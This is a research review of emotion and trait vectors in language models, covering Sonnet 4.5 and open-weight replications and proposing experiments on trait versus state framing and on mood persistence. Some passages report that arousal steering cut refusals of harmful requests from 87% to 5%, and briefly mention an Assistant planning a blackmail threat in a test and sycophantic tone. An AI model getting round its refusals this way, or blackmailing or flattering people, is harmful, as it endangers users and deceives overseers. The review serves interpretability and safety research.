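"If the other person is angry, be sorry" has the if-then form that Ryle gave to dispositions. An irritable character should follow a different rule and respond to anger with anger. Researchers could therefore look for temperament in these pairings, for instance by extracting them again from dialogues in which one participant has a short temper. The current pairings describe how the model predicts speakers in general will respond. They may also reflect the quality of the dialogues, which Sonnet 4.5 wrote and may have written better when the two assigned emotions went together naturally. None of the vectors showed an emotion lasting through a conversation, and a separate search for such a state found no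 clear evidence of one.

### Emotion vectors in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Sonnet 4.5's activations, but several groups have looked for similar structure in models with public weights. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. It used the same 171 words and the same "is feeling" wording with two small models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, but only nine stories per word instead of 1,200. Each model read stories by both models, so the team could separate the effect of the reader from that of the writer. Anthropic had not released its code, so the team reconstructed the method from the published description.

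Two other groups used Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with emotions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, averaged the activations at the last token of each comment and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that the classifier often confused counted as close.

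| Study | Text | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 generated stories per word | valence 0.81, arousal 0.66 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 9 generated stories per word | valence up to 0.76 (Apertus) and 0.83 (Gemma), arousal up to 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | for 44,728 single words, valence up to 0.71, arousal up to 0.23 |
| Choi and Weber | Reddit comments the model labelled correctly | significant match in 36 of 42 layers (Gemma) and 17 of 32 (Mistral) |

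The numbers are not directly comparable because Van der Ben and colleagues report results from the best of 31 or more layers, which favours high values, and Sun and colleagues tested their directions on isolated words, which indicate little about arousal without context. Still, valence appears in every study, including those based on human writing, so it isn't specific to Claude or to stories that models write.

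Arousal is less robust and depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Apertus, the correlation never rose above 0.21 in either model, but with stories by Gemma it exceeded 0.40 in both. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. If changing the stories can nearly erase a dimension as familiar as arousal, failing to find a trait-state dimension in one set of stories would be weak evidence that none exists.

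The studies also disagree about how emotions are arranged in the models. Sun and colleagues found a rough circle, as in a classic psychological model in which pleasant and unpleasant emotions can each be intense or calm. Choi and Weber found a V, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Their layout was also modestly curved, so single straight directions can only approximate it. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Sun and colleagues chose their axes to fit ratings of valence and arousal, while Choi and Weber derived the layout from the distances between emotions. Choi and Weber also kept only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so their results may favour obvious cases.

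*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found that emotion vectors from the later layers could be swapped between datasets with little loss of performance, which suggests that the directions are not tied to one collection of text. The models were worse at reasoning about emotions in complex scenarios, so having a usable direction for an emotion does not guarantee that a model understands when someone would feel it.

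Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their replication covers the geometry but not the causal effects. Sun and colleagues did steer. Pushing towards pleasantness raised the text's valence by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards higher arousal also reduced refusals on a test of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, while random directions had no systematic effect. They attribute this to words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", lying in a different part of the map from words typical of compliance, such as "sure", so that steering makes one group more likely than the other. This could explain some of the effects of emotion vectors on written replies, but it does not easily explain the preference experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 only had to choose between the letters A and B.

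The open models also differ in where valence appears. In Apertus, the first component was almost unrelated to valence until just past the middle of the network, where the correlation rose above 0.6 within a few layers. When Gemma read its own stories, the correlation reached 0.83 at layer 16 and fell to 0.14 at layer 17. Yet the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors remained fairly similar across Gemma's layers, so van der Ben and colleagues infer that the model had not lost the information about valence. Another difference between the emotions may have grown larger than valence and become the first component. A distinction between traits and states could likewise be present without appearing among the largest components, so researchers would have to test for it directly.

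## The same word in a trait prompt and in a state prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model distinguishes traits from states is to use the same word, such as "irritable", in two prompts that differ only in whether they present it as a trait or a state. Existing methods also change several other things. Persona vectors come from replies in which the model itself acts out a trait, while emotion vectors often come from stories about other people's feelings. A difference between the two vectors could therefore have little to do with how long the irritability lasts.

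### What the prompts ask for

Sofroniew and colleagues asked for stories about a character who "is feeling" an emotion. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, told models to pretend to be a human "experiencing anger right now". Lu and colleagues followed Chen's team in telling a model to show or avoid a trait. *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, an April 2026 blog post, used instructions to "act very" cheerful, for example, and to "fully embody" the cheerful trait. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, described people by their habits, such as betting large sums on a single hand of cards.

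| Source | Frame | Who has the quality | Text that supplies the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | state | a character in a story | the story |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues (best emotion vector) | state | a human whom the model plays | the instruction and a Reddit comment |
| Lu and colleagues | trait | the model | its replies |
| *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations* | trait | the model | its replies |
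| Kocielnik and colleagues (habit descriptions) | trait | a person whom the model plays | neutral passages |

Suppose a researcher compares an irritability vector from the third row with an anger vector from the first and finds a cosine of 0.5. The frames differ, but so do the words, the speaker and the type of text. Anger is also usually more intense than irritability.

Who is speaking can matter a great deal, since Sonnet 4.5 has nearly orthogonal directions for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other participant. A vector's effect also isn't limited to the person in the prompt. When Banayeeanzade's team added a sadness vector while a model continued a story about a man called Carlos, Carlos felt a pang of loneliness. At the highest strength, the sentence switched from describing Carlos to the first person, with "I'm all alone".

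The type of text used to make a vector has large effects even when the target stays the same. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took vectors from the last token and added them at the same two layers and strength. Vectors from sentences rewritten in an emotional tone produced the intended emotion in 73% of free-text answers, while vectors from short first-person descriptions of feelings did so in only 19%. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem with Big Five traits. Vectors averaged over the input prompt steered the model's choices most reliably, those averaged over its answers were less reliable, and those from the prompt's last token failed.

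Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice between a trait and a state. Banayeeanzade's team tried two prompts that asked for a very low level of an emotion and gave the same kind of examples. When the prompt told the model to pretend to be a human "experiencing" the emotion "right now", 77% of its free-text answers showed that emotion. When it told the model to simulate the language and tone of someone "feeling" it "at this moment", only 24% did. Both are state prompts, so a similar gap between one trait prompt and one state prompt could be due to wording alone, and researchers need to test several wordings of each.

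### Emotions and personality in the same models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built PsySET, a test suite for steering both "transient emotional states" and "stable personality traits". The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, sadness and surprise, and the traits were the Big Five. They applied it to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

They compared prompts and added vectors with two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the desired text, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. To measure emotion, they asked the model to choose its current emotion from a list and to describe it in its own words. They also borrowed indirect tests from psychology, such as completing "h_ll" as "hill" or "hell", inventing an emotional memory, and continuing an ambiguous scene. GPT-4o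 labelled the emotion in the free text. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Free text with the target emotion | Target chosen from the list | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Prompt with five examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
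| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

The vector's near-perfect score on the list depended on an instruction in the text used to build the vector. The team put the sentence "Pretend that you are a human experiencing fear right now", or a version naming another emotion, before each Reddit comment. When they left this sentence out, the share of correct choices fell from 98.6% to 5.7%, and success in free text from 73% to 46%. The vector was an average over all the tokens, including those of the instruction, so part of it may represent being told to have an emotion.

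The team measured personality with a questionnaire, short replies to everyday situations, and essays that a classifier scored for each trait. The classifier was right only 61% of the time on human essays with yes-or-no labels, so its scores are weak evidence. Prompts with examples separated extraverted from introverted models most clearly. But they also pushed nearly every reply to the everyday situations to 5 out of 5 for extraversion, which looks more like a fixed manner than a temperament that shows when the situation suits it. Neuroticism and agreeableness were hard to change in these situations even with strong prompts, perhaps because post-training had already made the models calm and agreeable.

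PsySET steers models toward both emotions and traits but does not directly compare the two. Banayeeanzade's team compared steering methods within each kind, using different words, source texts and measures of success for emotions than for traits. They ran the same safety and fairness tests on both and found, for example, that joy made models easier to talk into harmful answers and that conscientiousness reduced toxic language. But they did not match a trait with a related emotion, such as neuroticism with fear, and they report no cosine similarity between an emotion vector and a trait vector.

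Their scenes could still support a version of the calm-against-provoked test. Many of the emotion scenes are only mildly provoking. In one, a text message arrives late at night from an unknown number, and the model with the anger vector writes "I'm fuming" before it knows who sent it, as a character who was already angry would. A personality question for neuroticism describes someone who has lost his keys just before an important meeting, which would upset many people. If the team had used both kinds of scene for both traits and emotions, they could have checked whether a neurotic model stays calm until something goes wrong.

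### Cheerful and calm under a trait instruction

*Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, by an independent researcher, extracted vectors for words including "cheerful", "calm", "disgusted" and "annoyed" from Qwen3-14B. The model answered 100 questions, such as what it thinks of people who use a speakerphone in public, while acting "very" cheerful or calm. Each word's vector is the average activation at layer 22 of 40 over its replies, minus the average for ordinary replies.

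The prompt uses the word "trait", but the model has to show the quality fully and immediately. A cheerful person might well be annoyed by a loud speakerphone, but a model that must "fully embody" cheerfulness has to sound cheerful anyway, just as it would if the prompt had specified a passing mood. So the author describes "cheerful" and "calm" as tones, and thinks the method works best for tones.

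The vectors for "disgusted" and "annoyed" had a cosine of 0.89. Both words normally name states, so the result does not compare a trait with a state. The author warns that the values mean little in isolation because all the vectors point partly towards a general idea of tone, and that 100 short answers may be too few to separate similar behaviours. The shared direction alone could produce a cosine this high. For example, if acting out any strong attitude adds 6 to one activation number, while disgust adds 2 to a second and annoyance adds 2 to a third, the vectors are (6, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2). Their cosine is 36/40 = 0.90, although disgust and annoyance have nothing in common here except the acting. Subtracting the average over many emotions would largely remove the shared 6.

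The author also suspects that the vectors mix tone with opinion, since a reply in an annoyed voice tends to include the opinion that speakerphone users are annoying. The author doubts that the method can capture traits such as narcissism, because a narcissist can sound cheerful or calm.

Sycophancy illustrates the problem, since a sycophantic model's tone depends on the user. When the author subtracted the sycophancy vector during conversations with a cynical user, Qwen3-14B still echoed the user's cynicism. The vector seems to have captured a flattering tone rather than the tendency to go along with people. Chen's team did increase flattery in other models by adding a sycophancy vector, so the failure may be specific to this extraction or this model.

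### The nearest match to a fixed-word test

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that tests the same word in a trait prompt and an otherwise identical state prompt, though one may exist elsewhere. According to *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers typically study traits, roles, styles and emotional cues separately, which would help explain the gap.

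Kocielnik and colleagues came closest to this comparison. In some of their conditions, they kept a description of a habit fixed and changed the words before it. Three versions began with "Act as if you're someone who", "You are someone who" or "Someone who", and the fourth had no introduction. This separates telling a model to be a certain person from only describing that person. But every version describes a lasting habit, not a passing state such as being in the mood to gamble tonight. The researchers also used the versions to check that their results did not depend on one wording, not to measure the effect of each.

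Their main result is that steering can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its behaviour. They steered four open models with vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality profiles, then gave the models questionnaires and two games of risk. In one game, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some of them carry a penalty. The vectors changed the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the models' choices in none of the 40 combinations with a game. Vectors from the models' own cautious and risky choices had clear effects on every game and little effect on the questionnaires. If the missing experiment tests irritability, it should therefore score what the model does when someone insults it, because a vector could make the model call itself irritable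 without changing how it behaves.

### An experiment that isolates the frame

The experiment could use "irritable", "angry", "cheerful" and "joyful", which can all describe either a trait or a state. The first two are unpleasant and the last two are pleasant, and each pair has one word that leans towards a trait and one that leans towards a state. The sentences might be "Maya is irritable by nature" and "Maya is irritable right now", each followed by the same neutral text, in which Maya unlocks her shop and switches on the lights.

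The researcher would record activations only during the neutral text and average them over many names and neutral passages. The neutral text has the same tokens in both versions, so any difference in activations must come from the earlier sentence through attention. Small open models would be enough at first, since van der Ben and colleagues extracted usable emotion vectors with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones.

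Suppose again that three activation numbers represent pleasantness, intensity and how lasting a condition is. These values are invented:

| Word | Trait frame | State frame | Trait minus state |
|---|---|---|---|
| irritable | (−3, 2, 2) | (−3, 3, −1) | (0, −1, 3) |
| angry | (−4, 3, 1) | (−4, 5, −2) | (0, −2, 3) |
| cheerful | (3, 2, 2) | (3, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 3) |
| joyful | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 4, −2) | (0, −1, 3) |

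The average difference is (0, −1, 3). Pleasantness cancels because each word is compared with itself. If the researcher had compared an irritable person with someone who is feeling angry, the difference would have been (1, −3, 4), which reflects both the change of frame and the change of word. The four differences in the table point in similar directions, with no cosine below 0.83. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, their average would not represent a general distinction between traits and states.

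The researcher then tests the average difference on words that were not used to compute it, such as "anxious", "gloomy" and "jealous". For each new word, they check whether the trait version lies further along the average difference than the state version. Guessing would get about half of the words right, and would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time.

A direction could score well on new words just by detecting "by nature" and "right now", so the test also needs new frames, including some with misleading cues. "Maya is a person who is feeling gloomy today" describes a state but contains "person", and "Maya often feels gloomy" describes a trait but contains "feels". A direction that represents the distinction should classify both correctly. Training on some situations and testing on others, as in *From Representations to Behaviors*, would guard against a direction that works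 only on prompts set in Maya's shop.

### Length, tense and intensity

The example sentences have the same number of words, but a model might split them into different numbers of tokens, so the researcher should count the tokens too. Extra words can shift activations regardless of their meaning. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that added phrases, such as the opening "In a mental health support setting", to a sentence about feeling emotionally unsettled. The activations varied systematically with the added phrase, but the phrases also differed in length, which could explain part of the variation.

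"Is an irritable person" and "is feeling irritable" differ in verb form as well as in meaning. "Is irritable by nature" and "is irritable right now" avoid this because both use the same verb form. The researcher could repeat the test in the past tense, with "was irritable by nature" and "was irritable that day", to see whether the direction still works.

The test should also include sentences that are not about people, such as "Ireland is a rainy country" and "Ireland is rainy this morning". If the direction separates these equally well, the model may represent a general difference between lasting and temporary conditions and apply it to Maya. That distinction would be real but not specific to character. In a similar check, Kocielnik's team removed directions for surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, from vectors based on instructions to take risks, and only 32% of the vectors'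 effect on behaviour remained.

Intensity is harder to equalise. In the invented table, the average difference has −1 in the second position because someone who is angry right now sounds more worked up than someone who is angry by nature. A probe could then tell the frames apart by intensity alone. The researcher could ask people to rate how strong the feeling is in each sentence and keep only pairs with equal ratings. The prompts should also avoid words like "very" unless both frames contain them. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' short prompts, changing "very little" to "very intense" raised the share of answers with the target emotion from 60% to 80%.

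### Steering in calm and provoking scenes

Telling the trait and state frames apart does not show that a model uses the difference. To test whether it does, a researcher could subtract the activations for the same neutral sentence from those for "irritable by nature" and those for "irritable right now". Subtracting a neutral sentence with "by nature" from the first and one with "right now" from the second might cancel the difference the experiment is meant to find.

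The model then plays a shopkeeper whose temperament the prompt does not mention. In the calm scene, a customer asks when the shop closes. In the provoking one, he accuses the shopkeeper of cheating him and knocks over a display. A judge who doesn't know which vector the researcher added scores the anger in each reply from 0 to 10. Again, the scores are invented:

| Vector | Calm scene | Provoking scene | Rise |
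|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| State ("right now") | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Trait ("by nature") | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The state vector adds 3 points in both scenes, and the trait vector adds 3 only in the provoking one, which is the same pattern as in the calm-against-provoked test. These scores would be good evidence that the trait or state framing changes how the model reacts.

If both vectors gave 4 and 6, the trait vector would be acting as a present tone. The model might still distinguish the two sentences, but it would not use that distinction when someone adds the vector. If both gave 1 and 6, "irritable right now" might mean a short-lived readiness to get angry, which is one of its ordinary meanings. Repeating the test with "angry" could help, since "angry right now" more clearly describes someone who is already angry. If the trait vector left the scores at 1 and 3, the model might need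 to refer back to the original description when the insult arrives, which a fixed vector would not let it do.

As with persona vectors, testing at only one strength could mislead. A weak state vector might have no visible effect on a reply about closing times but still be enough to make the shopkeeper angry after an insult, so it would look like a trait vector. A scale that includes mild coldness as well as open hostility would make this mistake less likely.

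A further test would add the average difference between the frames to the activations for "irritable right now". The researcher would compute this difference from "angry", "cheerful" and "joyful" only. In the invented table it is again (0, −1, 3), and the sum (−3, 3, −1) + (0, −1, 3) = (−3, 2, 2) matches "irritable by nature" exactly. If a real model worked this way, adding the difference to the state vector would lower the calm score from 4 to 1 and leave the provoked score at 6. Adding a random direction of the same length should not have this effect. The prompt would have to not describe the shopkeeper's character, because in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering had no visible effect once the prompt described an extravert.

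Real scores will probably be less tidy, judging by an experiment that used prompts instead of vectors. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated people with neurotic or stable personalities responding to various cues. The neurotic ones reported arousal 0.43 higher than the stable ones after an alarming cue and 0.24 higher after a calm one. When the researchers removed the personality text, the gap fell below 0.01. The neurotic description had a larger effect after the alarming cue, as a trait should, but it also had a clear effect after the calm one. Irritability has a narrower trigger than neuroticism, so it might give a cleaner result.

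## Whether an emotion persists inside the model during a conversation

A person who is angry after an argument may stay angry while reading a train timetable. The equivalent in a language model would be an emotion that stays in the activations while the text is about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no convincing evidence of one. The emotion vectors they extracted from stories represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. The model can still retrieve an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant again, and researchers disagree about how closely this resembles a mood.

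### Emotions that follow the text

During a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion, and just before the reply they shift to the emotion of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues measured this in the eight test messages whose tone differed from that of a suitable reply. The average reading during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with readings just before it and 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message.

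Even within a message, the vectors don't always match how the speaker feels. In a variant of the Tylenol test, the user feels great because his pain is gone. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased activation along the "terrified" vector in the later layers, reflecting the danger he was in, even though he sounded just as cheerful.

Another prompt shows how far into a message an emotional word can affect the model's activations. A user who has been married for ten years says that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. In both versions, the user continues in the same words, saying that the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow and asking what to do. Any difference in activations on those words must come from "hard" or "good".

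In the early layers, the two versions differ at that word but hardly at all during the description of the party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector remains more active in the "good" version. The difference peaks at the word "throwing", continues at a low level through the party plans, and becomes large again just before the reply. The model is probably preparing a celebratory reply in one case and a more careful one in the other.

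The earlier word is still relevant because the party means something different if the marriage is in trouble, so this may not be a mood, even though it looks a little like one. If the user had asked about train times instead, a mood should have persisted, but an effect of reinterpreting the party would have disappeared.

Retrieval was clearer in 16 passages about two people with different emotions, such as an anxious man and his calm friend. When a later sentence referred to the friend only as "her", activation of the vector for her emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" does not indicate calmness, so the model must have retrieved that information from the earlier sentence.

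An emotion vector can also stay active for long stretches when the subject doesn't change. In one transcript, a user wanted features that would keep young, lower-income players spending on a game of chance. The anger vector stayed active while the Assistant reasoned about the harm, then fell as it refused and offered other help. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was high while the Assistant planned its threat but dropped when it answered a friendly email from the chief executive, whereas a person who had just blackmailed a colleague would probably still be tense.

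### The search for a lasting state

The story vectors come from text in which the emotion is apparent, so they could miss an emotion that a character has but isn't showing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to build a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it affected the words at that point. They created dialogues in five conditions, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. They combined the dialogues, recorded activations during that character's turns, and trained a logistic regression classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activation numbers for each emotion and picks the most probable one. There were 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. These are the results on the 10% of the data that they kept out of training:

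| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| The character doesn't express it and discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character doesn't express it and writes a story | 76.0% |
| The character doesn't express it and discusses other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topic, the closest equivalent to the angry man reading a timetable, gave the lowest accuracy, though still nearly six times chance. On their own, these figures would be fairly good evidence for a lasting emotional state.

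However, the classifier did badly on ordinary documents, a test that the story vectors had passed. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and its activations were very weak throughout. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues. For example, a model asked to write dialogue for a secretly jealous character might often include a rival, and a classifier could learn to associate rivals with jealousy. The held-out dialogues would not expose this mistake because they would contain the same quirks. The classifier was also more accurate for hidden emotions than for openly expressed ones, which is suspicious.

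The lack of emotional content in the top passages does not by itself show that the probe fails to track unexpressed emotion, because such a probe should sometimes activate on bland text. A researcher would have to check whether the speaker had been upset earlier in the document. The probe's weak activations are stronger evidence against it.

Sofroniew and colleagues leave two possibilities open. The first is that the model represents a lasting emotion nonlinearly. For example, two activations might have the same sign when a speaker is angry, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs when the speaker is calm. Together the two activations would distinguish anger from calm, but logistic regression would fail because no weighted sum of them can separate the two cases.

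The second possibility is that the emotion is implicit in the keys and values that attention uses. As *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, each token contributes a key and a value at every attention layer. For each later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and weights each value according to how well its key matches. An insult could produce a value that carries anger but has no effect on a later passage about train times, because none of the queries there match its key. A probe of the activations during that passage would not detect the anger, but the model could still retrieve it if the text returned to the insult.

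### How long a user's emotion stays readable

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) measured how long information about a user's emotion remains in a model's activations during its reply. They used about 400,000 short texts, mostly Reddit comments and rewritten versions of them, which a language model had sorted into six emotions and a neutral category. Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B answered messages from this collection in up to 512 tokens. Zhang and Zhong trained a probe on activations from random points in the replies and told it how far into the reply each point was. They then tested whether the probe could identify the original message's emotion from activations 0 to 400 tokens into the reply.

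The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens, though the probe became less accurate with distance. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster. Disgust also faded faster than anger, even though the models represent the two similarly. Zhang and Zhong plot the decline but don't state the accuracy at particular distances. Their separate probes at the end of the prompt identified the emotion 79% of the time in Qwen and 77% in LLaMA, compared with 14% for guessing.

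These results show that the models retain information about the user's emotion, which is different from the Assistant having that emotion. By default, only 18% of Qwen's replies and 16% of LLaMA's replies to angry messages sounded angry. The researchers suggest that anger lasts longer because an assistant responds to it with a long calming or sympathetic explanation. If so, the probe may partly be detecting sympathy in the reply. The subject of the message, such as football, would probably also be detectable after 300 tokens, so detecting an emotion that late doesn't show that the model is in a mood.

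Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes a related distinction between being upset and believing that a friend is upset. Similarly, an actor must keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. Williams thinks Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors may work more like beliefs about what characters, including the Assistant, feel than like emotions. If so, even a signal for the Assistant's own anger could be a record of how the character should sound.

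A stricter version of this experiment would have the model process the same 400 tokens about train times after an angry message and after a calm one, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in the reply. To distinguish the Assistant's anger from the user's, the researcher could use the separate vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the current speaker and the other participant. If only the other participant's anger remained readable, the model would be retaining information about the user's anger.

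### Emotions across several turns

Zhang and Zhong studied single replies, but a mood should also carry over from one reply to the next. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight open models through 100 ten-turn conversations each, with another model playing the user. They built probes for wellbeing (happy or sad), interest, focus and impulsivity.

A model's emotion scores at the start of one reply and at the start of the next had a median correlation of 0.50. Either some emotional information carries over, or the conversation keeps producing similar scores. Each conversation had a single topic, which could account for much of the correlation.

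The researchers also replaced the user's next message with a question, such as asking the model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9. Emotion scores at the start of the answer had a correlation of only 0.12 with those at the start of the reply to the original message. The conversation was identical up to that last message, so a strong mood from earlier turns should have affected both scores. The correlation was almost as low, at 0.15, when the question was about the length of the previous reply, so the drop had little to do with asking about feelings.

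This suggests that the latest message matters much more than any lingering state, as Lu and colleagues concluded from models' positions on the Assistant Axis. But the model had to answer with a single number, and an emotion that would affect a chatty reply may not affect a number. Martorell and Bianchi also left the question out of later turns, so they did not test whether the earlier emotion returned when the conversation resumed.

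Average scores also changed gradually over ten turns. Wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while impulsivity rose by 0.64. A gradual change in mood could produce this pattern, but so could the conversations' increasing length and changing content.

Emotional language can build up more sharply. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that the average frustration score of Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth under repeated pressure. But each turn added pressure and could add another frustrated reply for the model to continue from, which might explain the rise without a lasting mood. A test for a mood would require the user to become friendly and change the subject.

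Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, examined what happens when the subject changes, but they studied behaviours rather than emotions. They tested whether three open models tended to repeat a refusal, a sycophantic answer or a hallucination on the next turn. They added the probability that a behaviour recurs after it has occurred to the probability that it stays absent after it was absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. In one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing and complied 67% of the time after complying, for a sum of 1.57. The average across all six datasets was 1.31, and hallucination had the lowest values, around 1.12.

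The researchers arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. Similar questions would produce similar behaviour even in a model that ignored its history, so some of this apparent persistence may come from the questions. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carryover weakened. This counts against a mood-like explanation, because a mood should also affect unrelated tasks.

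### Whether retrieval can amount to a mood

Human emotions usually continue without fresh reminders. Psychologists call this carry-over from one moment to the next emotional inertia. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on software that recognises emotions in conversation, summarises this research as finding that past emotions predict later ones but gradually decay towards a baseline. Some brain circuits appear able to sustain an emotional state through their own activity. Zare cites a hypothalamus experiment by Vinograd and colleagues (2024) in which some patterns of stimulation produced a lasting change in such a state, while the effects of others faded.

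Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, count this kind of persistence as part of an emotion. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last longer than a reflex but end sooner than a mood. They argue that nothing similar happens in Claude because each pass through the network has a fixed structure, with no sustained shift in how the model weighs incoming information. In their view, an emotion vector influences the next token in the same way as any other feature of the context.

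They are right that Sofroniew and colleagues did not demonstrate such a shift, but a fixed structure doesn't rule one out. Attention weights depend on the activations, so frightening text could in principle make a model attend more to threats for the rest of a conversation. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

Persistence is also not clearly distinct from retrieval. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, earlier computations affect later ones only through attention and the choice of words, so the model has to rebuild any lasting emotion at each new token. It cannot pass the emotion from each token to the next indefinitely, because information moves up at least one layer each time attention carries it to a later token. In a model with 40 layers, such a chain would end after about 40 tokens. After that, the model would have to attend to tokens further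 back or recover the emotion from the words it had written.

The stored keys and values persist during a conversation, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes them as an internal state that summarises the past sequence. But a record can persist without the emotion it describes, as a diary entry about a quarrel can last for years without anyone being angry. Williams similarly distinguishes a pain that starts sharply and then subsides from a standing belief that stubbing a toe hurts. Stored values that no later token uses are more like the belief.

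What matters more is how selectively the model retrieves the emotion. Suppose a user insults the Assistant, asks for some train times and then mentions the insult again. A probe for the Assistant's anger might give these invented readings:

| Kind of retrieval | During the insult | During the train times | When the insult comes up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when relevant | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| At every token | 8 | 5 | 7 |

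The first pattern is ordinary memory. The second could reasonably count as a mood if the anger also affected how the Assistant wrote about trains. People sometimes prolong a bad mood by dwelling on an insult, and it is still a mood. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 fit the first pattern better, though none used exactly this test.

Research on human moods suggests a way to test for the second pattern. Williams reviews evidence that people in a bad mood notice more negative things, recall more negative memories, interpret ambiguous situations more pessimistically and become more sensitive to losses. None of the three main studies of emotion-like states in models that Williams assesses, including the one on Sonnet 4.5, tested for these biases. A researcher could insult the Assistant, give it an unrelated task, and then show it an ambiguous note from a stranger, such as "Fine, do it your way." If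 the insult made the Assistant more likely to read the note as hostile, the anger would be affecting a judgment unrelated to the insult. The results might depend on the emotion, since angry people can judge ambiguous situations more optimistically than frightened people.

Steering could help separate an emotion in the activations from one in the words. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes two-turn tests that include a condition with steering in the first turn but not the second. If the second reply still sounded emotional, the cause could be the words of the first reply or the keys and values the model stored during steering. A researcher could test this by keeping the words, recomputing the keys and values without steering, and checking whether the effect remained.

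A developer can also add emotional inertia outside the language model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with an external record of valence, arousal and dominance (how in control someone feels), which a fixed rule updates during the conversation. A simple rule might multiply the current anger by an inertia setting after every neutral message. At a setting of 0.95, an anger of 10 would still be about 6 after ten neutral messages, but at 0.5 it would be close to 0. In the paper's experiments, agents with moderate inertia stayed upset for a while and then recovered. Those with the high setting of 0.95 did not recover before the conversation ended, even though the dialogue included a reconciliation. This behavior is much closer to a human mood than anything researchers have found in a language model's own activations.

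### Why a lasting mood would not be a trait

Even if a model's anger lasted through a whole conversation, it would still be a state, because it would end when the conversation did, unless someone copied the text into a new one. A model with the trait of irritability might begin every conversation calmly, but it would become angry more easily in each one.

Gemma 27B's rising frustration over eight turns is a change of state, at least in how it writes. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a high level of negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. This difference is evidence of a tendency, because it describes how the models respond whenever users put them under this kind of pressure.

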